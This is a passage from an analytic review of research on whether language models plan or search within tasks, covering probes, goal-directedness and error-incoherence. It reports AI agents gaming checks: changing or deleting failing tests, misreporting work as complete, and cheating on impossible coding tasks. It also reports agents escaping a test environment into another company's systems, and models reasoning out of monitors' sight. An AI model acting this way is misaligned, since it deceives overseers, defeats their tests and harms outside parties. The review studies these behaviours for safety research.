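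### How far ahead the activations reach during a trace

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at each token of a model's reasoning to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning trace. They studied Qwen3-32B and a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had trained with GRPO on the experiment's 12 kinds of task.

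In one task, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, and its trace counts through the digits one by one. The probability the probe gave to the right answer rose from 51%, about chance, just before the smaller model counted the final digit to 97% just after. The whole sequence was in the prompt from the start, so a network that counted ahead of its text could have had the answer much earlier. In another task, the model has to decide whether two points lie on the same loop, and again the probe could read the answer only after the trace had followed a complete path or loop.

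On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes picked up some information about the answer within the first few tokens. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues regard the early signal as a rough impression of the answer. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the signal was strong, it skipped 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the digit-counting ones, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points. Boppana and colleagues found a similar contrast between questions that need recall and those that need several steps.

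The probes detected little of the path to the answer. For the smaller model, their top five predictions usually included the right token one or two places ahead, but were less accurate further ahead. They predicted the length of a trace reliably only when it depended on something visible, such as the number of digits to count.

This is good evidence that the models didn't do these calculations ahead of their text. It is weaker evidence that they had no plan, because a plan need not include the answer, the exact words or the length. In the hexadecimal problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied, the decisive step was choosing to convert the number to decimal. A network could settle on that method several sentences in advance without any of the three probes detecting it. Esakkiraja and colleagues could sometimes predict a tool call before the reasoning began, so at least some decisions about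 what to do next can be detected early.

### Good moves and false descriptions in tic-tac-toe

The models that played four-in-a-row made little use of the deeper moves in their traces, but they could still have been looking ahead in their activations. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) investigated this possibility in tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could calculate the best moves in every position. They used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to write out their reasoning and then choose a move.

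The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in 77% of positions it had not trained on, compared with 43% for the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The 77% is less impressive than it looks because a random move is often a best move. With at most two legal moves, the model was right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for a random choice. With five or more, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice.

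Nagar and Tan then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt. In the table, 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance and 1 means it is always right.

| What the probe tried to read | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game (early, middle or late) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation (for example, a guaranteed win or a need to block) | 0.69 | 0.68 |

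If the model looks ahead internally, its activations should reveal the strategic situation, which depends on what can happen later. Training made the model much better at choosing moves, but the strategic situation became no easier to read from its activations. The stage of the game, which follows from the number of pieces on the board, did become more prominent in the activations of the middle layers.

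The model's choices also don't look like the results of a search. When the researchers rotated or reflected a position, the model chose the corresponding move only 57% of the time. Even when each version had a single best move, it did so only about 60% of the time, whereas a player that searched correctly would always do so. Presenting the board as a grid of characters instead of in words reduced the share of best moves from 73% to 44%.

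The probes could still have missed some lookahead, because they read the activations before the model had written any reasoning. But the traces that Nagar and Tan print don't describe the game reliably. In this position, it is X's turn:

```
 .  O  X
 X  .  X
 O  .  O
```

The model correctly played in the centre, which won along the middle row, but its reasoning claimed a win on the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right, where O already had a corner. In another trace, the model described a board with one O and six empty squares as having two Os and one empty square, but still chose a best move.

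A third trace contains what looks like real planning, but it gets the board wrong. The model, playing O, writes that if it takes a certain square, X will have to block in the centre, so O can force a win. X already has the centre. O has only two legal moves, and X can win immediately after either, so the model's move counts as a best move only because the alternative is equally bad.

Nagar and Tan chose these traces as illustrations, so they don't show how often such errors occur. In the first two, though, the good move can't have followed from the description. The researchers also took pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and copied the activations at the answer position from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the change. The same swap at three earlier layers had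 no effect, which suggests that the choice takes shape near the end of the network. The pattern view fits these small models better than the search view, though they may be too weak to search.

### Changing an answer without writing

In most models, the fixed stack of layers limits how much the network can compute before it writes a token. Huginn, a latent reasoning model with 3.5 billion parameters, avoids that limit by passing its activations through the same four layers repeatedly. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* tested it on 260 multiple-choice questions, running 30 passes on each. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its last layers can turn the activations into an answer after any pass.

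This model reversed its answer in 32% of cases without writing anything, so a learned style of writing can't explain the reversals. For example, when asked how starfish are classified, it first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

The model also took longer on harder choices. Its answer probabilities kept changing for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. When the researchers removed the correct option, the probabilities never settled firmly on any of the others.

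These reversals may come from gradual refinement rather than search. The model's first passes may produce a crude guess based on related words, which later passes improve until a different answer leads. That would not be backtracking in the usual sense, because the model doesn't return to an earlier state and try another branch.

It is also unclear whether reversals improve the model's answers. Reported accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal. If that figure is relative, the model was right in about 52% of those cases and 39% of the others. But the two groups contain different cases, so the reversals may not have caused the difference. It would be better to compare accuracy just before and just after each reversal in the same cases, which is possible because the model's answer is readable after every pass.

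Repeated layers may not be limited to small research models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses them.

According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without written steps when their base models predict text more accurately, and some architectural changes also help. The UK AI Security Institute reports the same trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the Institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without written working, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

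The limits measured on star graphs may therefore be too low for the newest models. It is hard to say by how much, because the time a student needs to solve a problem doesn't translate into a number of planning steps. A model might solve a problem that takes a student 40 minutes by looking further ahead, or by recalling a method that makes most of the steps unnecessary.

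## Measuring whether behaviour within a task is goal-directed

A model that can plan, in its text or in its activations, may not do so when a task calls for it. Its score can't show whether this happened, because a model may score low either because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal. Suppose two models build equally poor towers of blocks. The first can't measure blocks accurately, but it may be using all the ability it has. The second can measure them accurately but measures each block only once before it starts building, so it falls short in goal-directedness.

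### Predicting a score from separate skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this distinction into a formula. They compare a model's actual score with the score it would get if it used its abilities fully:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

All three scores are averages over many runs. A GD of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than choosing at random. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

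The predicted score comes from testing the necessary skills one at a time. In the simplest task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two of several blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its error. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

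Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The possible towers are 18, 16 and 14 centimetres, so random choices average 16. If the simulated builder finds the best pair 90% of the time and the second-best pair otherwise, the predicted score is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 16 = 17.8. If the model's own towers average 17, then

GD = (17 − 16) / (17.8 − 16) ≈ 0.56

A model that was worse at measuring might have a predicted score of only 17. If its towers also averaged 17, its GD would be 1, although the towers were no higher.

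In a second task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers while some actions went wrong and irrelevant text from Wikipedia appeared. The last task combined the earlier ones, and models had to find out the heights themselves.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often fell short in measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when the estimate was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when building was part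 of a longer task.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, but they stayed well below the predicted height. The models ranked in much the same order across the four tasks and in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly stable property of a model, though all these tests involved blocks.

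One weakness of the method is that a model might also perform below its ability on single-skill tests, which would make the predicted score too low and GD too high. Another is that the model might be pursuing a goal other than the stated one. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because the result depends on how finely the observer specifies the goal. For example, a model that measures each block once is poorly directed towards building the highest tower, but it could be perfectly directed towards building a fairly high one quickly. They accept that taking ability into account could prevent some absurd results, such as crediting a stone with the goal of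 reaching cheese because it moves as well as a stone can. The dependence on a stated goal seems harmless when judging performance on a set task, but it matters more for anyone trying to discover a goal that nobody specified.

A larger limitation for judging reasoning traces is that Everitt and colleagues could not systematically evaluate reasoning models. They tried some, but the models often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

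### Better actions that a model doesn't choose

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for unused ability in the activations of one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, and two Qwen2.5 models. In one task, the model crossed a 5 × 5 grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. In the other, it shopped for a product on a simulated website. The researchers trained a probe to tell from the activations which of the available actions was better. In the grid, the better action was the move with the shortest remaining path, judging by what the model had seen so far. In the shop, it was the product that led to a higher reward when the same model continued from there 40 times.

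| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shop | 40–44% of decisions | 8–13% |

In the shop, the models themselves chose the better of two products only about half the time, as a coin toss would.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models can represent the value of an action without reliably using it. But a probe is trained on the right answers, so it may combine information that the model never combines. When they pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the models' choices changed little and inconsistently. A steering vector based on how the activations naturally differ between better and worse actions worked better, raising the larger Qwen model's average shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452. So the model could use at least some of the information, though the improvement was modest.

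A model's activations can also represent what it is about to do. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next subtask. Three tokens before the model began the code for a subtask, this output alone yielded a correct description of the subtask more than 90% of the time. Copying the output into an unfinished program in another programming language made the model write the same operation there about 87% of the time, so the heads represent the aim and not just the next few words.

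Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model rereads this goal from the prompt, compares it with the code written so far and works on what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. Their evidence is that when they changed what the heads read from the prompt halfway through a subtask, the model switched to a different one.

This is good evidence that a goal influences what the model writes, but weaker evidence of planning, because the prompt had already listed the subtasks in order. Models of this size also did not reliably persist when they met obstacles, and persistence is one requirement of the looser, behavioural sense of "optimizer".

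### Too much persistence

Other models persist even when they shouldn't. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where carrying out the instruction would be unsafe, unreliable or impossible. On average, the agents set out to do it in 80.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 84.4% of cases but completed the action in only 21.1%. It lacked the ability to finish, whereas the models that measured each block only once didn't use an ability they had.

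Persistence can also make a model worse at reaching its goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models worked towards one goal at a time and could switch when another became more attractive. GPT-5 stuck with its current goal more than people did and completed slightly fewer goals, an average of 36.7 compared with 38.6 for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and once in each. A system that compared the consequences of staying and switching should have switched more often.

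Earlier text can also make a model less consistent in pursuing its goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes trading agents whose task was to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from weaker agents that had drifted from it, they often drifted too.

### A reasoning model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They had gpt-oss-20b find its way to a goal square, one move at a time, on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before it moved. The share of its moves that were the best available fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in mazes.

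The researchers then rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, all of which left the difficulty the same. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, whereas a model that relied on familiar layouts should have done worse on some versions. By contrast, the small models that Nagar and Tan trained on tic-tac-toe often chose a different move when the board was rotated. The two tests aren't quite equivalent, because Arghal and colleagues compared average performance, which can stay the same even if the model makes different mistakes on each version.

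Arghal and colleagues next added a locked door and a key. When the model needed the key to get through, it reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. The key was a mild distraction, since over 97% of all moves were still optimal, but 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards it. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of their role in games. If so, the model used a learned association in addition to the goal in its prompt. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than without the key (71% against 76%).

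A bad move doesn't show a lack of goal-directedness if the model represents the grid inaccurately. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations from before it began to reason. The probe got only about 70–75% of cells right. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid. They take this as a sign that many failures came from inaccurate representations.

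This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random move would fit the reconstructed map. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so many moves will fit even a mistaken map by chance. The share was indeed highest on fairly open grids (88%) and lowest in mazes (37%). The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall, 87% against 82.5%. The researchers attribute this to having reduced each blurred position to a single cell. But they could change the model's moves by editing its activations only when they edited every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the model acts on the map they decoded.

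A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves, using activations from before and after its reasoning separately. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the earlier activations and 66.5% from the later ones. The later activations also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. For sequences of five or more, the earlier activations gave better predictions, with all five moves correct in 7.3% of cases.

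Random guessing would predict five moves in a row correctly only 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because paths across a grid often repeat a direction. A probe that detected only that the goal lay to the right could predict "right" five times and sometimes be correct. The activations may therefore encode a general direction more than a plan. After reasoning, they mostly reflect the next move, which makes sense for a model that chooses one move at a time and can retrieve later moves from its written reasoning if needed.

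### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached goal-directedness through mistakes. If a capable model pursues the wrong goal, it should go wrong in the same way each time. If it is what they call a hot mess, its failures should differ from one attempt to the next. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

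Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, the researchers ran tests on the model's code and counted each failed test as an error. If a model fails a test with probability p, its average error on that test is p, of which p² is bias² and p(1 − p) is variance. Suppose two models each fail an average of 20% of a program's ten tests. One always fails the same two tests, and the other has a 20% chance of failing each of the ten.

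| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails each test 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models programming tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. In a blog post about the paper, they call this their most robust finding.

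The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

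Letting the models reason more reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers, or *ensembling*, reduced it more. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and doesn't change the bias, and o4-mini's results followed this rule for up to 32 answers. With four answers, the second model's variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and its bias would stay at 0.04, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo an action and try again.

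Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Objections to the conclusion

Error-incoherence describes only a model's failures. A model that fails each test 1% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though it succeeds 99% of the time. RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, makes this point with a nearly perfect model whose variance is a thousand times its bias, and asks why anyone should expect such a model not to pursue a harmful goal coherently. A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that if the model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would at least vary from one attempt to the next. This is a reasonable reply about unintended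 goals, but it leaves open whether the model selects its actions for their consequences, which it could do in every attempt, including the failed ones.

Another author agreed in the same discussion that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers then revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. This description fits the results better than the paper's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent "in several settings".

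Models also tend to reason longer on hard questions, so difficulty could explain why their errors scatter. One commenter thought the finding was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence. On a single test it equals 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model fails, so it falls as the model fails more often.

Hägele and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long argument can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one can, whichever model writes it. A simpler possibility is that the model reasons for longer when it is unsure, and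 that unsure attempts may end in more varied answers. The experiments with reasoning limits support this, because extra reasoning mostly made the errors less scattered, when it should have made them more scattered if length were the cause.

A competent optimizer can also make scattered errors. A program that searches for solutions to Countdown puzzles, but picks its first moves at random and stops after a fixed number of steps, will fail on different puzzles each time. Its error-incoherence will be high even though every attempt is a search for the target. A program that always multiplied the two largest numbers first would make the same errors each time without looking ahead. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in games where a predictable player loses. That doesn't affect the paper's results, because its questions and programming tasks have fixed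 right answers, but it would matter in negotiations or security.

The block towers show how a consistent habit can produce scattered errors. A model that always measures each block only once will choose different wrong blocks on different attempts, because the measurement errors are random. Its failures would look incoherent even though they all had the same cause, too little measuring.

The paper's experiments were also unlikely to show a model consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues say they don't believe their tasks involved meaningfully misspecified rewards. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake would dominate the errors of more capable models. RobertM adds that even a large bias needn't indicate a different goal, because bias can come from a lack of ability, as it did in the smaller models that couldn't keep following the path to the minimum.

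A commenter who defended the paper argued that scattered failures count somewhat against the system being very capable and having the wrong objective, because such a system would normally have no reason to vary its behaviour. The commenter called the result "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems about right.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to find out what caused these failures. The model may have lost track of something it read earlier, failed to look for information it needed, or understood the situation and chosen badly anyway. Researchers could repeat the failed attempts, first placing the relevant information just before the decision, and then explicitly inviting the model to gather more. A failure fixed by the first change would mean the model had lost track of the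 information, while one fixed by the second would mean it hadn't looked. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the rise with longer reasoning, but nobody has yet run these tests on the paper's data.

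## What each view implies about consequentialist optimization within a task

A model can choose actions for their consequences and still choose badly, so scattered errors or a detour to pick up a useless key don't show whether it is choosing that way. An optimizer in the strict sense needs both a search and an objective. The search view and the pattern view differ on whether the model searches, but neither explains where the objective comes from or how long it lasts, which matters at least as much for safety.

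### If the trace is a search

If the search view is right about a particular trace, the model generates options, predicts their results and chooses based on those predictions, so it meets the strict definition at least until the trace ends. The search happens in the text, but it is still internal to the system made up of the model and its trace, because the model writes the text and reads it back without outside help. This is a reply to the possible objection that Hubinger and colleagues had an internal search in mind.

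A search accepts whatever passes its goal test, including solutions that nobody intended. Imagine a model that tries candidate solutions one at a time and stops at the first success. If each candidate has probability i of succeeding in the intended way and probability u of succeeding in some other way, the first success is unintended with probability

u / (u + i)

With u at 1%, this is about 5% when i is 20%, and 50% when i is also 1%. If no intended solution exists, every success is unintended. Real candidates aren't independent draws, but the formula shows how a model could cheat rarely on easy problems and often on hard ones without any change in its objective. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on versions of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle that allowed cheating. Most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. But a simple habit of cheating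 when stuck would produce the same trend.

Consequentialist optimization within a task doesn't imply that the model has goals that outlast the task, because the objective may come from the prompt, as it does in Countdown. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue with Jeremy Gillen, the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott distinguishes systems that work towards the same goal in every context from systems that can work towards goals, but whose goal, if any, depends on the context.

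*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* offers some evidence that current models are of the second kind. DeepSeek-R1 can reason about consequences, knows a lot about how developers train AI, and sometimes games its rewards. Yet its traces from ordinary training tasks show no sign of scheming (performing well in training to protect long-term goals). The same is true of R1-Zero, whose training put no pressure on the traces to look harmless. This is weaker evidence about newer models, which can reason more without writing it down. A model whose goal lasts for only one task can still do harm if the task takes days and the model has access to other people's computers.

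### If the trace is a learned style

On the pattern view, a model assembles its strategies from ones in its training text, so strategies absent from that text should be rare. MacDermott's example is an AI that runs short of graphics processors (GPUs) for its experiments during a six-month research project. It might know how to break into a server and use the GPUs there, but never consider doing so, because the researchers it learned from don't work that way. How reassuring this is depends on the training data, and the internet contains many descriptions of people cheating and breaking into computers.

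Supporters of the pattern view also sometimes overlook that where a procedure came from doesn't determine what it does. Evidence that backtracking comes from pretraining is therefore not evidence against search. A child who learned long division by copying a teacher's examples is still dividing. Likewise, a model is searching if it correctly lists options on a new problem, calculates where each one leads and keeps the best, even if it learned to do this from text. The *Stream of Search* models, for example, learned to search by imitation.

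The pattern view lowers the estimate of optimization only where the written steps don't contribute to the answer, as in the traces from swapped mazes and in much of the checking after a model has settled on its answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes how reinforcement learning could produce such steps. Suppose a model decides on loan applications, and training happens to reward approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Some of the model's early explanations will precede a rewarded decision by luck. Training then makes those explanations more common, even though they didn't contribute to the decision.

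Even a motive that a model writes down can have little effect on what it does. *why do models task game* reports experiments on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which often wrote that it would submit an honest program and then added something like "But wait, I want to pass". The researchers resampled five of these sentences until the model no longer expressed the wish. Cheating fell by only about 5 percentage points on average, which may be due to chance. The effect may have been small because the model still took the consequence of failing into account in other words. In a typical replacement, it noted that a single failed test would mean no reward at all.

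### Many candidates, shallow evaluation

Between these cases is a model that considers many options but looks only a little way ahead, as the models did in four-in-a-row. Such selection is weak, but it adds up. Suppose the model rates n options, its ratings have a correlation of ρ with the options' true values, and it takes the one with the highest rating. If ratings and values follow a normal distribution, its choice will be better than an average option by

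ρ × E(n)

standard deviations, where E(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws. E is 1.16 for 5 options and 2.25 for 50. With poor ratings (ρ = 0.3), the model gains 0.35 from 5 options and 0.67 from 50, whereas one that acted on its first idea would gain nothing. With good ratings (ρ = 0.9), 5 options are enough for a gain of 1.05. Breadth can therefore partly make up for shallow evaluation, which fits the finding that models with broader trees won more games.

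A model like this chooses actions by their consequences, but only the near-term ones. It should be good at finding shortcuts with immediate benefits and bad at foreseeing problems several steps later. For example, a coding agent might make a failing test pass without considering that a colleague will read the change.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports another sign of weak selection. Reasoning models took exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions with different point values and a limited budget of reasoning. A model that planned by consequences would look at the points first, but the correlation between a question's points and the effort the models spent on it was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 respectively. Harder questions did get more effort, but apparently because the models kept going once they had started one. In the 20-question exam, effort correlated far more strongly with a question's position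 (−0.48) than with its points, and later questions got less effort.

### Rewarding whatever improves the answer

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that training on results makes models harder to understand and more dangerous. According to Demski, GPT-4, an ordinary chat model, processes its own step-by-step reasoning much as it processes a person's writing, and nobody trained it to prompt itself cleverly. If the reasoning improves its answer, this is probably because of what the text means. The training behind o1, by contrast, rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. That includes better reasoning, but also wording that steers the model to the right answer in ways no reader could detect, and in principle even a language the model invents.

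This resembles Kambhampati's account of a trace as an addition to the prompt, but it leads to a more worrying conclusion. If reward strengthens whatever works, a trace could lose its meaning while the model gets better at pursuing the reward. Evidence for the pattern view would then not be reassuring. Demski thinks GPT-4 is roughly doing what it appears to be doing, and that developers who give up this property will have to specify what they want much more precisely.

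*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) supports the premise with a training experiment. When a checker tested only whether the output gave the right results, the model learned to satisfy it without solving the problem as intended. After 500 training steps, its reward was about 3.5 points higher than a stricter checker would have given. Training with the stricter checker produced no such gap. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to guess an answer and then verify it for a similar reason, since a reward for matching the right answer always favours this over giving up.

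Several readers disagreed with Demski in the comments. One expected the models' goals to stay local to the training task, and pointed out that chess programs have long been superhuman without seeking power outside the game. Demski replied that language models deal with the real world far more than chess programs do, so a chess-like skill at getting results would be more dangerous in them.

The same commenter argued that frequent feedback limits the methods a model can learn, and that training with rare feedback would be too slow to compete. Demski gave three counterexamples: rewarding a model only for a complete formal proof, for winning a text-based game, or for correctly predicting a program's output. The commenter replied that the claim was about tasks lasting a year or more. R1-Zero's training on final answers showed that Demski was right about shorter tasks.

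Others saw readable traces as a benefit, because people could read them to find out whether a model had acquired unwanted goals. This works only if the traces continue to reflect how the model decides. One proposal was to paraphrase traces during training, so that only their meaning could help the model. Demski liked the idea but warned that the paraphrasing would have to break up every hidden pattern. Rewarding traces for being understandable wouldn't be enough, since understandable text can still contain hidden patterns.

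### Habits that add up to consequentialism

Gillen and MacDermott disagree about what must happen inside a system that behaves like a consequentialist. Gillen describes a spectrum of algorithms, from programs that repeat a memorized sequence of actions to programs that choose every action by working backwards from a target outcome. Programs in between have memorized more abstract patterns, so they can handle less familiar situations.

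Gillen expects an AI capable of original research to be close to the planning end. Research constantly requires noticing that some knowledge is missing, finding a way to get it and using it to plan further. A model that has learned to do this in thousands of different situations should also notice when it lacks GPUs and find a way to get them.

MacDermott doubts that there is a single scale. A system could choose its chess moves by looking ahead and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard. It might also become more capable by memorizing better evaluations and habits, without searching any more. These habits could produce consequentialist behaviour within one domain and still leave arbitrary gaps. For instance, some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name, so whether they can use a fact in planning depends on the direction in which they learned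 it.

For Gillen, the decisive test is whether planning still works when completely new obstacles appear, since memorized plans are least useful there. Any algorithm that passes counts as consequentialist, even if it consists of many small habits. The test is demanding because an observer has to know enough about the system's history to rule out repetition, and has to see it overcome a variety of obstacles. Gillen also suggests that if a chain of thought makes a model's planning robust, a second algorithm is running on top of the language model. What researchers know about how language models generalize may not apply to that second algorithm.

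Gillen and MacDermott didn't resolve their disagreement about the GPU example. Gillen claimed that any original six-month project has more than ten parts that are less similar to the training data than a plan to obtain GPUs is. MacDermott couldn't refute this but remained unconvinced, because how widely a learned pattern applies depends on how the system learns.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This resembles the kind of plan Gillen expected. But breaking into computers is the skill that a cybersecurity test calls for, so the agents may not have left their usual domain. A research agent that did the same to finish a biology project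 would be stronger evidence.

### A test that no honest program can pass

The two views are easier to compare in a smaller case. A coding agent has to write a program that recognizes prime numbers, but one of the six tests wrongly requires the program to reject 7. An honest agent writes a correct program, passes five tests and reports the faulty one. An agent can pass all six only by changing the test or making its program give a wrong answer for 7.

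Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created tasks like this from two standard coding benchmarks. They told the agents to follow the written description if it conflicted with the tests, so every pass was a cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one set based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of the corresponding set of short programming problems. Similar behavior occurs in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that deleted a test it had failed to update and then reported the work as complete. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the study's 8,600 real sessions.

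A single cheat is compatible with both views. The agent may have looked for a way to get six passes, or it may be repeating a trick that earned reward in training. The two views' predictions differ more when the circumstances change.

| Change | Search view | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|
| The budget grows | The agent considers more routes and cheats more often | The extra text is mostly repetition, and cheating changes little |
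| The goal changes, so that passing the test no longer counts | The agent stops cheating | The agent carries on, unless the new wording triggers a different habit |
| The usual route is blocked | The agent looks for another one | The agent gives up or keeps trying the same one |
| The setting is new | The agent finds shortcuts there too | Shortcuts are rare, because the agent hasn't learned any for that setting |

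The evidence on how budget affects cheating slightly favours the search view. In the tasks based on real software with directly contradictory tests, letting agents submit several times raised average cheating from 33% to 38%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, including sales and customer service. All six models tested at different levels of reasoning effort cheated more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But each also cheated less with more effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning, so some cheating may be a quick habit that a little thought corrects. More effort also does not reliably improve honest work. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a leaderboard of AI agents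 on which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the short problems with contradictory tests under loose instructions, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. This drop is consistent with the model searching for whatever the prompt asks for, but a model that had simply learned to follow such instructions would do the same. Zhong and colleagues also made a smaller, more informative change. They removed the words "and pass all tests" from the loosest prompt, and both GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The aim of passing the tests evidently didn't depend on those words. It may have come from training, or the presence of tests may have been enough.

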